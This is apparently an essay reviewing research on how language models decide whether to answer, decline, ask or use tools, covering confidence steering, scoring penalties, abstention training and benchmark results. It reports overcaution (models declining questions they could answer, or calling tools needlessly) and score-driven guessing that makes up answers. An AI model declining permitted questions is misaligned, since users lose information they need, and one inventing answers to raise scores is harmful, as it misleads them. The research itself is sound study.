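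Other recent work has begun to map the parts of the network that carry out the choice. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) locates components that contribute to answering or declining. It distinguishes this choice from the refusal of harmful requests, for which earlier work had found a small set of components. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) adds ambiguous questions as a third reason for declining. A pattern that makes a steered model decline could be tied to any of these reasons.

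### Confidence first, the option to decline second

The entity experiments involve an all-or-nothing signal, known or unknown, but a threshold needs a signal that comes in degrees. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) set out to show that models have such a signal and use it. Their work, done mainly at Google DeepMind, borrows its design from animal experiments in which a rat or monkey can take a test or opt out. They propose two stages, in which the model first forms a level of confidence and a policy then applies a threshold to it.

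In the first phase, models answered 1,000 four-option factual questions and could not decline to answer. One question asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen option. Such raw probabilities are usually too extreme, so the researchers used a separate set of 1,000 questions to rescale them to roughly match the model's accuracy. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, got 63.7 per cent right. Its rescaled confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on the calibration questions but only 0.75 on the 1,000 questions used in the later phases.

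Measuring confidence at this point was a good choice, because a low value measured while the model could decline might only have shown that it was about to decline.

In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option, to decline. GPT-4o declined 56.6 per cent of them, answered 30.0 per cent correctly and got 13.4 per cent wrong. An increase of 0.1 in its first-phase confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points. The researchers fitted a curve to these choices and found that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77 per cent, which they call its implicit threshold. That figure is not very firm, because it depends on the other predictors in the calculation. The coefficients they give for confidence alone put the threshold at about 56 per cent.

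They then compared confidence with three rival explanations: the difficulty of the question, how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia, and the question's topic and wording, as summarised by a separate language program. With all predictors in the same statistical model, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any rival.

The competing predictors were measured crudely, though. The summary of topic and wording kept only 23 per cent of the variation in the program's output, and the Wikipedia search found nothing for 320 of the 1,000 questions. Confidence also did not predict declining to answer especially well in absolute terms. On a scale where 0 is no better than always predicting the average rate and 1 is perfect, confidence alone scored 0.11 and all the predictors together scored 0.14.

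Kumaran and colleagues measured difficulty by running GPT-4o on each question 20 times, shuffling the options, and taking the proportion of right answers. This proportion measures GPT-4o's unaided competence on the question. It only weakly predicted whether GPT-4o would decline to answer, scoring 0.02 on the same scale, and added almost nothing once confidence was included. The result supports the claim that confidence drives the choice, but it also means that GPT-4o's choices followed its confidence much more closely than its competence.

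A rough calculation also suggests that GPT-4o's choices about which questions to decline were much closer to random than to perfect selection. GPT-4o got 637 questions right when it had to answer and 300 when it could decline. If its answers would otherwise have stayed the same, it declined 566 questions, about 337 of which it would have got right. Declining 566 questions at random would have left about 276 right answers and 158 wrong ones, while GPT-4o's choices left 300 and 134. As a two-level confidence signal, its declining has an AUROC of about 0.55. This figure is approximate because GPT-4o's preferred answer changed on 18 per cent of the questions between the phases.

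The prompt may partly explain why models declined when their confidence was low. It warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, told the model to decline if it saw no "clearly correct" one, and added that "it's better to be safe than sorry". A model that follows those instructions will decline when no option stands out, which is roughly what low confidence means here. The caution therefore came from the prompt, and the model chose only which questions to decline. Even so, Llama 3.1 70B declined just 4 per cent of the questions, too few to include it in the analysis. The finding that confidence predicts declining "across all models" thus applies only to the four that declined often enough.

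### Pushing confidence up and down

Confidence and declining to answer could be correlated because of a common cause, such as unusual wording that lowers a model's confidence and also makes it more likely to decline. In the third phase, the researchers therefore changed the model's confidence directly. This required access to its activations, so they used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model.

To build the steering pattern, the researchers selected 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred answering to declining and 25 on which the preference was slight, then subtracted the average activations for the second group from those for the first. They added the pattern, or its opposite, while Gemma processed 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma declined about 28 per cent of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest towards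 high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent. The added patterns were at most 6 per cent of the size of the activations, far smaller than those in the entity experiments, so it is harder to attribute the effect to disruption of the network.

The pattern might represent both confidence in the answer and a readiness to decline. Kumaran and colleagues took it from the second phase, when declining was already available as the fifth option, and sorted the questions by the gap between Gemma's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining. The two groups of questions therefore differed in how close Gemma was to declining as well as in how sure it was of the answer. The researchers used this phase because they wanted the steering pattern to come from the context in which it would be applied, which is standard practice. A pattern taken from the first phase, when Gemma could not decline,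 would have been a cleaner test of confidence.

They also used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so that the contrast would reflect confidence rather than success. This suits their purpose, but the pattern was therefore not designed to separate Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Steering had a small effect on accuracy. When it cut the share of questions answered from 93 to 33.5 per cent, accuracy on the questions Gemma still answered rose from 53.7 to 59.2 per cent.

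The researchers then used mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect among possible intermediate steps, to examine two ways steering might work. It might shift confidence from declining towards the answers, or it might change the policy, so that Gemma declined more or less often at the same level of confidence. They attributed 67.1 per cent of the effect to the shift in confidence and 26.2 per cent to the change in policy. The confidence share stayed at about 70 per cent when they controlled for difficulty, including difficulty measured by Gemma's own success rate.

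In this analysis, however, the shift in confidence is almost the same thing as the choice it is meant to explain. It equals the change in Gemma's probability for its best answer minus the change in its probability for the fifth option. Gemma always gave the most probable response, so it declined exactly when the fifth option was more probable than every answer. A measure of the gap between those probabilities is bound to account for most of the effect. The 67.1 per cent is therefore weak evidence on whether Gemma declined because it estimated that it would be wrong. The change in declining after a small push is stronger evidence.

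### Instructed thresholds

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues changed the policy without manipulating confidence. They told each model to judge privately how likely its answer was to be correct, answer if that probability was above a stated threshold, and otherwise choose an option that meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. They varied the threshold from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. GPT-4o declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase predicted its choices about as strongly as the threshold did.

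A fixed habit of declining certain kinds of question would not produce this pattern, since the questions were the same at every threshold. But GPT-4o did not apply the thresholds accurately. Under the fitted rule, it was as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence was 80 per cent and the threshold was 46. At about 54 per cent confidence, it would have declined half the time even at a threshold of zero, which was in effect an instruction to answer everything.

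The other models behaved differently, as the results of Kumaran and colleagues show:

| Model | Declined in the second phase | Implicit threshold | Threshold at which it declined half the time when 80% confident | AUROC of answer probability | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 46% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 54% | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 76% | 0.68 | 0.56 |
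| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 67% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

DeepSeek came closest to following the instruction, although without it DeepSeek had declined by far the most questions. The researchers suggest that the models differ in how heavily they weigh an error against an unnecessary refusal, and they leave open whether training is the cause. This variation is consistent with the two-stage account, because models can use confidence in the same way and still have different thresholds.

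With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma declined less than 5 per cent of questions until the threshold reached 80, and the threshold had no significant effect. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one under which Gemma declined every question at a threshold of 100. Thirteen of the 20 produced more than 80 per cent declining at that threshold, so the result was not peculiar to the chosen wording. Still, Gemma's knowledge was the same under every prompt, yet whether the threshold affected its choices depended on the wording. An internal signal may be present all the time but control the choice only under some instructions.

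### Stated confidence as a second signal

Answer probabilities come from the same computation that selects the answer, so a sceptic could say that a model chooses "none of these" simply because no other answer has a high probability, without evaluating itself. To look for something more like self-evaluation, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own first-phase answer and had it choose one of ten descriptions of its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

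These statements predicted accuracy poorly, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.60, but for all four models they helped predict whether the model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for answer probabilities, difficulty, topic and wording. For GPT-4o in the second phase, adding the statements raised the fit from 0.15 to 0.22. The two kinds of confidence were only moderately correlated. The researchers conclude that both reflect a richer internal state, and that declining depends partly on an evaluation separate from the strength of each answer.

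Probes gave some support to this idea. They could predict both kinds of confidence from Gemma's activations just before it answered, in the phase without an option to decline, and they predicted each kind well beyond what the other could explain. Activations at the end of the question, before the options appeared, predicted neither. The signal therefore arises when the network processes the four options, and the experiment does not show that it would exist for a question without answer options.

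The second signal is weak evidence for self-knowledge, however, because it hardly separates right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also trained a probe to predict whether Gemma's answer would be correct. It reached an AUROC of only 0.59, and it did not help predict declining once they had accounted for the two confidence measures. They conclude that the model has no privileged access to the correctness of its answers. Other information in the same activations did predict declining quite strongly after the same adjustment, but they do not know what it represents.

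### What a causal role establishes

Suppose a patient fetches her notebook for a telephone call whenever she feels tired. Her tiredness causes her to fetch it, and nobody could learn of that tiredness from the call itself. Whether she is anticipating a memory lapse depends on whether she forgets more when she is tired. If she does not, she will have the notebook open during many calls she would have remembered anyway and closed during some that she forgets.

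The steering experiments establish the first part for language models. A small internal change alters the decision to decline while the question stays the same, so a model like Gemma probably doesn't decline purely by the category of the question. The results with instructed thresholds show that the model can also combine the internal signal with a rule supplied by someone else.

Some evidence also suggests that the signal is specific to each model. Kumaran and colleagues used GPT-4o's success rate to measure how hard questions were for Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen. Each model's own confidence still added substantially to the prediction of whether it would decline to answer. The success rates of Gemma and GPT-4o had a correlation of only 0.44, so there could be many questions that one model can answer and the other cannot.

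But a signal can be specific to a model without being informative about that model's success. Every network computes its own probabilities, and some of the differences between networks may be noise or a bias toward certain kinds of answer. The signal counts as self-knowledge only if the model's confidence predicts its own successes better than an outsider's estimate does, and the model declines questions when that confidence is low. Kadavath and colleagues tested the first condition and found a small advantage for the model's own confidence, but their models had no option to decline. Kumaran and colleagues gave their models that option but did not test whether a model's confidence predicted its success better than another model's confidence did. Letting Kadavath's models A and B decline questions that only one of them can answer would test both conditions.

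## The view that these choices are trained habits

A language model may decline a question because training rewarded it for declining similar ones. On this view, the model has learned to link features of the prompt, such as an obscure name or a missing detail, to a response such as "I don't know", a clarifying question or a web search. It does not have to estimate whether it would fail this time. The apparent anticipatory compensation would then be situational, like the notebook rule that the woman and her therapist agreed on months ago.

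In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. When the prompt told the models to make their best guess, o4-mini got 20.2 per cent right and GPT-5-mini 21.8 per cent. Without that instruction, o4-mini declined 2.6 per cent of the questions and GPT-5-mini declined 63.2 per cent. The models' knowledge differs too little to explain this gap, so it presumably comes from how OpenAI trained them.

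### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this grading teaches models to guess. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing scores better on average whenever it has any chance of being right. OpenAI's summary of the same name, written for general readers, uses the example of an unknown birthday. A made-up date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so over thousands of questions a model that invents dates will outscore one that admits ignorance.

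Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance may score below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Developers consult such scores when they choose training data and methods, so the scores can shape a model even if nobody trains it on the tests.

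In the 2026 version, GPT-5 answers each SimpleQA question twice and declines if its two answers disagree. The published scores imply that this safeguard cuts wrong answers from about 44 to 14 per cent of all questions. It also lowers accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who looks only at accuracy will leave the safeguard out.

Pre-training already inclines a model to guess. Kalai and colleagues prove this by treating the model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A pre-trained model generates errors at a rate at least about twice this classifier's error rate. (The exact bound subtracts two terms, which are small if the model is well calibrated and false statements far outnumber true ones.) No pattern connects a name with a birthday, so the classifier does badly on birthdays that are rare in the training text. If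 a fifth of birthday facts appear there exactly once, the model should invent at least about a fifth of the birthdays it gives, even if the text is free of errors and includes many admissions of ignorance. The pre-trained network may well contain the known-name signal that Ferrando and colleagues found, but later training has to make that signal stop the model from guessing.

It is almost self-evident that guessing maximises a right-or-wrong score. Whether such scores made real models guess is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from following a model through its training. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this in *AbstentionBench* with Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. Training on example conversations and human preferences made the model better at declining most kinds of unanswerable question. It became worse at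 this after the next stage, reinforcement learning on maths problems and instructions with checkable results. The incentive argument predicts this decline, but the researchers only observed the stages and did not vary the reward.

### A stated penalty for errors

Kalai and colleagues propose to write the scoring rule into the question. For a threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). Answering then earns on average

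*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints it as 2.) A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. With a 70 per cent chance it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should decline. This is the threshold rule in different units: a wrong answer is four points worse than a right one, and declining is one point worse.

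Examiners have long penalised wrong answers, but stating the penalty in the model's prompt is new. It allows a test of whether the model changes how often it declines to answer when the penalty changes. If declining were a fixed response to certain questions, the model would not adjust.

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of early 2026 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With one exception, the models declined more as the threshold rose. Under a penalty of one point, GPT-5 scored 0.05 per question when the prompt left out the penalty and 0.18 when the prompt stated it. But the models still answered too often at penalties of 3 and 9 points, where all four scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

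Smaller models hardly adjusted. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights on 500 factual questions, using Kalai and colleagues' wording. Half the prompts also included an instruction to reply with only an answer or the words "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions the models declined.

| Prompt | No threshold stated | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
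|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised the rate of declining from 20 to 91 per cent. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed that rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models declined slightly less often at the higher threshold, which a model would not do if it were comparing a steady estimate with the number in the prompt.

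A model that already declines 93 per cent of questions has little room to decline more, which may explain its result. But Moon also tested four other models that declined between 38 and 66 per cent with the added line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points. Another possible explanation is that the models put their chances of being right below one half on almost every question. That would have been a serious misjudgement, since Moon could use the models' own assessments of their answers, rescaled to match their actual accuracy, to pick out 46 per cent of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, and 71 per cent of those answers were right.

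Moon then removed the need for an estimate by showing the model its own answer, stating the probability that this answer was correct, and asking whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Some of them may have relied on their own assessment of the answer over the stated figure. Still, most of these models seem to respond to the offer of "I abstain" and largely ignore the threshold. *I-CALM* (2026) also states payoffs in the prompt of an unchanged model. Moon reports that its models responded far more to a reward for declining than to a penalty for errors, although a model that maximised its score would take account of both.

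So the habit view describes these small models well. It describes the larger ones less well, since their declining does respond to the stakes.

### Training by category

A developer who wants a model to decline, ask or search can begin with a list of situations. AbstentionBench distinguishes six: questions nobody can answer, false premises, answers that may have changed since training, matters of opinion, missing facts and unclear intentions. For each one, the developer writes example prompts with suitable replies, then adjusts the weights until the model replies that way. The model learns to say that nobody knows yet who will win a future election, and to search the web for yesterday's football results. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, an owner whose dog needs 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give, and the model should ask for the dog's weight.

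Every model needs the dog's weight, however extensive its medical knowledge. The developer can therefore train any model on the same examples without testing its knowledge, and the resulting habit contains no information about the model's competence. The habit still works for questions like this one because every model's unaided competence on them is close to zero, so a rule that covers the whole category is also right about each case.

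The rule does worse where models differ, as with village mayors whom only some models can name. Trained habits may also not extend beyond the examples used to teach them. Tülu 3 became worse at recognising when a problem was missing facts, and most of the decline occurred during training on example conversations. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that those conversations included few such problems.

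### Training on the model's own record

Training can instead begin by testing the model. In *R-Tuning* (2024), Zhang, Diao and colleagues had a model answer questions with known answers, then trained it to say that it was sure on the questions it had got right and unsure on those it had got wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes this as building examples around the model's "apparent knowledge boundary".

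Suppose two models go through this procedure. The first can name the mayor of one village, and the second can name the mayor of another. They receive opposite labels for the same two questions, and after training each expresses doubt about the question it failed. Although an observer sees only a habit, its content comes from the model's own results, and nobody could have worked it out from the questions alone. A habit can therefore store self-knowledge. The same would be true of the woman's notebook rule if her therapist had tested her and found that she forgets telephone calls but remembers conversations in person.

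Toolformer, which Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to tools. The model goes through a large body of text and proposes places to insert a call to a calculator, a search engine or another tool. The software runs each call and keeps it only if seeing the result makes the model clearly better at predicting the words that follow than it would be with no call or with a call whose result is hidden. The researchers then train the model on the text with the remaining calls included. For example, the model might propose a calculator call before "29" in the sentence "The theatre sold 348 of its 1,200 seats, or 29 per cent". If the model already predicts "29" with confidence, the result barely helps and the software discards the call. The software keeps the call if the model would otherwise predict the number poorly. The model therefore trains on examples of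 tool calls that improve its own predictions.

To apply such lessons to new questions, the model has to link them to something it can detect when it meets those questions. This could be an internal signal such as the known-name pattern. In that case, training would have built the mechanism that the internal-estimate view describes, and the two views would describe the same mechanism at different times. But the model could instead learn a general rule to doubt obscure topics. That rule would match most of the labels, because most questions that one model fails are hard for other models too.

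Moon's training experiments can distinguish these outcomes. He trained OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, to answer or decline each of 2,276 trivia questions according to its own estimated chance of being right. As a control, he trained another copy on labels from a different model. The copy trained on OLMo 3's own labels chose no better than the control, and Moon concluded that it had learned a general sense of difficulty. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, did choose slightly better after training on its own labels. This result shows that the second kind of training can store something specific to the model, but a single training run and 500 questions can't show how often it does.

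OLMo 3's learned behaviour also depended heavily on wording. At a stated threshold of 0.75, it answered 1 per cent of the questions. With the words "Keep your reply to a few words" added in front, it answered at least 93 per cent. It also answered fewer questions at a threshold of 0.3 than at 0.5, when it should have answered more. The training had covered only the thresholds 0.5 and 0.9, and a version trained on four thresholds got the order right, but the request for brevity still made that version answer 93 per cent. Such a request does not change what a model knows, so although the labels may have come from self-assessment, the disposition they produced behaves like a habit tied to particular wording.

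### Rewards for declining

Reinforcement learning can use the model's own results as they accumulate. In a common method, the model writes several responses to the same question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If right answers score 1 and everything else scores 0, "I don't know" never scores higher than another response, and it becomes less likely whenever the group contains a right answer. In *TruthRL* (2025), models trained with this reward quickly reached the point where they declined almost no questions. When "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1, the models continued to decline some questions.

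With 1 point for a right answer, this three-way reward matches the scoring in the earlier example of three systems, where answering scores better on average than declining only if the chance of being right is above 0.5. Training therefore pushes the model to answer questions it usually gets right and decline those it usually gets wrong, without developers having to identify either kind. The reward for declining sets the threshold, so if declining earned half a point, the chance of being right would have to be above 0.75. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) confirms across several models that developers can use this reward to trade accuracy against wrong answers. Moderate rewards for declining reduced wrong answers without much harm to performance, especially in larger models.

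The method can also fail badly. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and "I don't know". *KARL* (2026) points out that declining then scores above the average whatever its exact reward, as long as a wrong answer scores less. The model learns to decline more and more until it collapses and does not recover. Its final habit reflects how weak it was early in training.

Even without a collapse, gains are uncertain. Terven and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-14B to answer or decline at thresholds stated in the prompt. They compared several versions of reinforcement learning and found no consistent differences. A penalty that varied with the threshold did not reliably beat a fixed one, so the experiment provides no evidence that the model learned to use the threshold.

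Terven and colleagues had more success with a separate selector than with reinforcement learning, though the comparison is uneven because the selector had about four times as many training questions. They trained it on 8,000 of the model's answers, marked right or wrong, to decide whether to release a proposed answer to a question. On trivia questions, the selector released 30.9 per cent of the answers, and 14.5 per cent of those were wrong. A simpler filter based on the model's own rescaled confidence released 20.2 per cent, with 23.0 per cent wrong. On a second collection of questions, the selector scored worse than declining everything, because it had been fitted to the model's record on trivia, which was a poor guide to its performance on other questions.

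### When the stored record goes out of date

Labels based on a model's own test results describe the model as it was when tested. Suppose a developer trains a model to decline the questions about village mayors that it got wrong, then continues its training on local newspapers. The model may now be able to name the mayors but still decline to, much as a patient whose memory has recovered may keep writing down every call. If later training instead erodes what the model had learned about some places, it may still answer questions about them confidently.

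A model that declines questions out of trained habit should go on declining them for a while after it learns the answers. This lag should not appear if the model relies on a signal it computes afresh for each question, such as how widely it spreads its probability over possible answers, because that signal would change along with its knowledge. A researcher could test this by teaching a model the answers to half of the questions it has learned to decline and counting how many of those it still declines.

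The existing evidence bears on this only indirectly. Tülu 3's later training changed how readily it declined, but that shows a habit weakening, not one persisting after its reason has gone. *KARL* describes a collapse that comes closer. A model that declines everything makes no attempts, so training has no right answers to reward and the model gets no evidence that it has improved. As long as a model still attempts some questions, reinforcement learning keeps updating the record, but only until training ends.

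Some outdated habits do more harm than others. A model that still calls a calculator after becoming good at arithmetic wastes a little time, but one that still declines medical questions it could now answer leaves its users without information they need.

### Tests on unanswerable questions

AbstentionBench was the first broad test of whether models decline when they should. It draws more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues used it in 2025 to test 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Scores ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on one set of medical cases with missing details. Larger versions of the same model did hardly any better than smaller ones.

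In the result that drew most attention, two reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of thought before answering, declined unanswerable questions 24 per cent less often on average than the models they were built from. They did worse even on maths and science, the subjects of their extra training, and often made up the missing information. Their chains of thought contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers did. The researchers suspect that the training rewarded definite answers, which agrees with the incentive argument. Both models are now old, though, and two cases are weak evidence about today's reasoning training.

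A system prompt describing situations that call for abstention made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with no significant increase in needless abstention. This external compensation suggests that the models could recognise many of these situations but were not disposed to act on them.

Later training has aimed at that disposition directly. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward for declining according to the model's other attempts at the same question, which indicate how confident it is. On AbstentionBench, the paper reports the best results so far in five of six categories, with no loss of accuracy. The method beat a fixed three-way reward on only 17 of 31 datasets. Training can thus undo at least some of what Kirichenko and colleagues observed, and the exact way the reward is calculated matters less.

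A model can do very well on unanswerable questions using only category rules, because the questions are unanswerable for every model. This limits the tests' use in deciding between the two views. Testing how models treat gaps in their own knowledge requires questions that have answers.

### Similar accuracy, different willingness to decline

AA-Omniscience consists of such questions. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis built it from authoritative sources in 42 subjects, among them law, health and software. Models work without tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define a hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that are not correct:

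hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined).

This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy, the share of all questions the model answers correctly.

The first edition of the test included models with similar accuracy but very different hallucination rates. Jackson and colleagues give the accuracies, the first two hallucination rates and a net score for Claude Opus 4.1. The other figures in the table are approximate and calculated from these.

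| Model (2025 edition) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Declined or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 49% | 31% | 33% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave the same number of right answers, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude Opus 4.1 was right slightly less often and declined almost three times as many questions as GPT-5. All three models had the same instructions and nearly equal knowledge, so knowledge alone does not explain how often they declined.

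The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has dropped questions that had become too easy, so its figures are not comparable with those of 2025. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads with 79 per cent accuracy and a net score, right answers minus wrong ones, of 67. It therefore answers about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly. That is roughly 57 per cent of the questions it does not answer correctly, a share known as the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent, but is less accurate. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest, 8 per cent, so a model evidently does not need much knowledge to abstain.

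### Different thresholds, the same kind of estimate

Almost all of these findings are compatible with the view that models have internal estimates, since training may change only the threshold for acting on an estimate and not the estimate itself. Two patients can be equally good at predicting which calls they will forget, even if one fetches her notebook at the slightest doubt and the other only when she is almost sure she will forget. Kumaran and colleagues found that implicit thresholds varied widely among models whose declining followed their confidence, and thresholds also differ among models that can escalate decisions to people. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 might have estimates of similar quality and still decline at very different rates.

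GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA fit this reply. Without an instruction to guess, the model answered 36.8 per cent of the questions and got 43 per cent of those right. When the prompt told it to guess, it answered almost all the rest too, and its right answers rose from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent of all questions, so it was right on only about 9 per cent of the additional questions. If its other answers stayed the same, its choice to answer or decline has an AUROC of about 0.73 as a two-level confidence signal. OpenAI's training may have made GPT-5-mini cautious, but the model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, and it answered nearly all of them when told to guess.

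A habit of declining certain questions could explain that only if it picks out hard questions and gives way to an instruction to guess. In the invented example with three systems, the rule that declined every question about small villages reached an AUROC of 0.75 without any information about the system itself, so GPT-5-mini's 0.73 doesn't require such information either. Because o4-mini declined so rarely, we can't tell from its record whether it lacks a usable estimate or has one and almost never acts on it. An experimenter could find out by raising the stated penalty until o4-mini declines about as often as GPT-5-mini, then checking whether the questions it declines are the ones it otherwise gets wrong.

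## The view that systems register their limits but fail to act on them

A model that rarely declines, such as o4-mini, may still have a usable estimate of its competence. On the third view, models often contain information that they will probably fail, but it has too little influence on whether they decline, ask for help or call a tool. Such a model would resemble the patients who can list their difficulties but start work as if they had none.

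If this view is right, the network already contains information about the model's limits, and developers only have to get the model to use it when choosing whether to answer, abstain, ask for help or use a tool.

### Overuse and underuse of tools

Researchers have tested the view most directly on tool choice. Overuse means calling a tool for a task the model would have got right unaided. Underuse means attempting a task unaided, and getting it wrong, when a tool would have helped. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, measure overuse with a simple formula. Let α be the share of questions a model answers correctly without tools, and β the fraction of those questions on which it calls a tool when it has one. Then

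overuse rate = α × β,

which is the share of all questions on which the model makes a needless call. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, the rate was 66.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 30.3 per cent for Mistral-7B. The rate can't exceed α, so it makes weak models look restrained. Llama solved about 82 per cent of the problems unaided and Mistral about 51 per cent, which means that Llama called a tool on roughly 80 per cent of the problems it could solve and Mistral on roughly 60 per cent.

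Needless calls do little harm if a tool is reliable and uses few resources, but Qian and colleagues also found problems that a model solved without a tool but got wrong with one. Even a call that uses few resources isn't justified if the tool has nothing to do with the request. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models called such irrelevant tools in 19.8 per cent of test cases and open models in 37.5 per cent.

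Qian and colleagues argue that models overuse tools because they cannot recognise when their own knowledge is enough. To correct this, they train models on worked solutions that explain at each step why a tool is or isn't necessary. This training lowered Llama's overuse on GSM8K to 37.8 per cent but left it almost unchanged, at about 35 per cent, on harder maths problems. GPT-4o wrote the explanations and marked the steps that needed tools, so the training taught general rules about what models find hard.

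On the third view, systems recognise their limits but do not use that recognition. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MeCo, a method meant to make use of it. The model first answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it needs a tool and gives a short explanation. A probe then scores the model's activations at the "Yes" or "No". Correct "Yes" answers tend to score higher than mistaken ones, and correct "No" answers lower, so the researchers set a separate threshold for each answer to decide whether to accept it. With a short prompt, MeCo raised Llama-3-8B's share of correct decisions on one benchmark from 58.3 to 74.0 per cent. After the researchers had trained the model on 4,000 examples of tool decisions, MeCo added only 1.5 points.

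The correct decision in these tests depends on the request, not on the model. A question about recent news needs a search and one about the Earth's orbit does not, whichever model receives it. A probe can therefore do well by detecting the type of request, which requires no information about the model's own competence.

### Need measured separately for each model

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, judge whether a model needs a tool by how well that model answers without it. They ran each model ten times on each question without tools, sampling its tokens with some randomness. They counted the tool as needed if any of the ten answers was wrong, and as unnecessary otherwise. They then ran the model once with the tool available and recorded whether it called the tool.

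The researchers gave four small open models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search engine for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat falsehoods that many people believe. The arithmetic ranged from sums like 21 + 59 to chains of 39 one-digit numbers. The models' need for a tool did not match their use of it on 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the researchers' counts.

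| Task and model | Needed but not called | Called but not needed | Call rate when needed | Call rate when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 76% | 45% |
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 30% | 15% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 26% | 14% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 25% | 31% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B | 17.9% | 13.2% | 32% | 18% |
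| TruthfulQA, Qwen3-4B | 18.7% | 23.1% | 40% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 14.9% | 43% | 21% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 20.1% | 12.7% | 26% | 17% |

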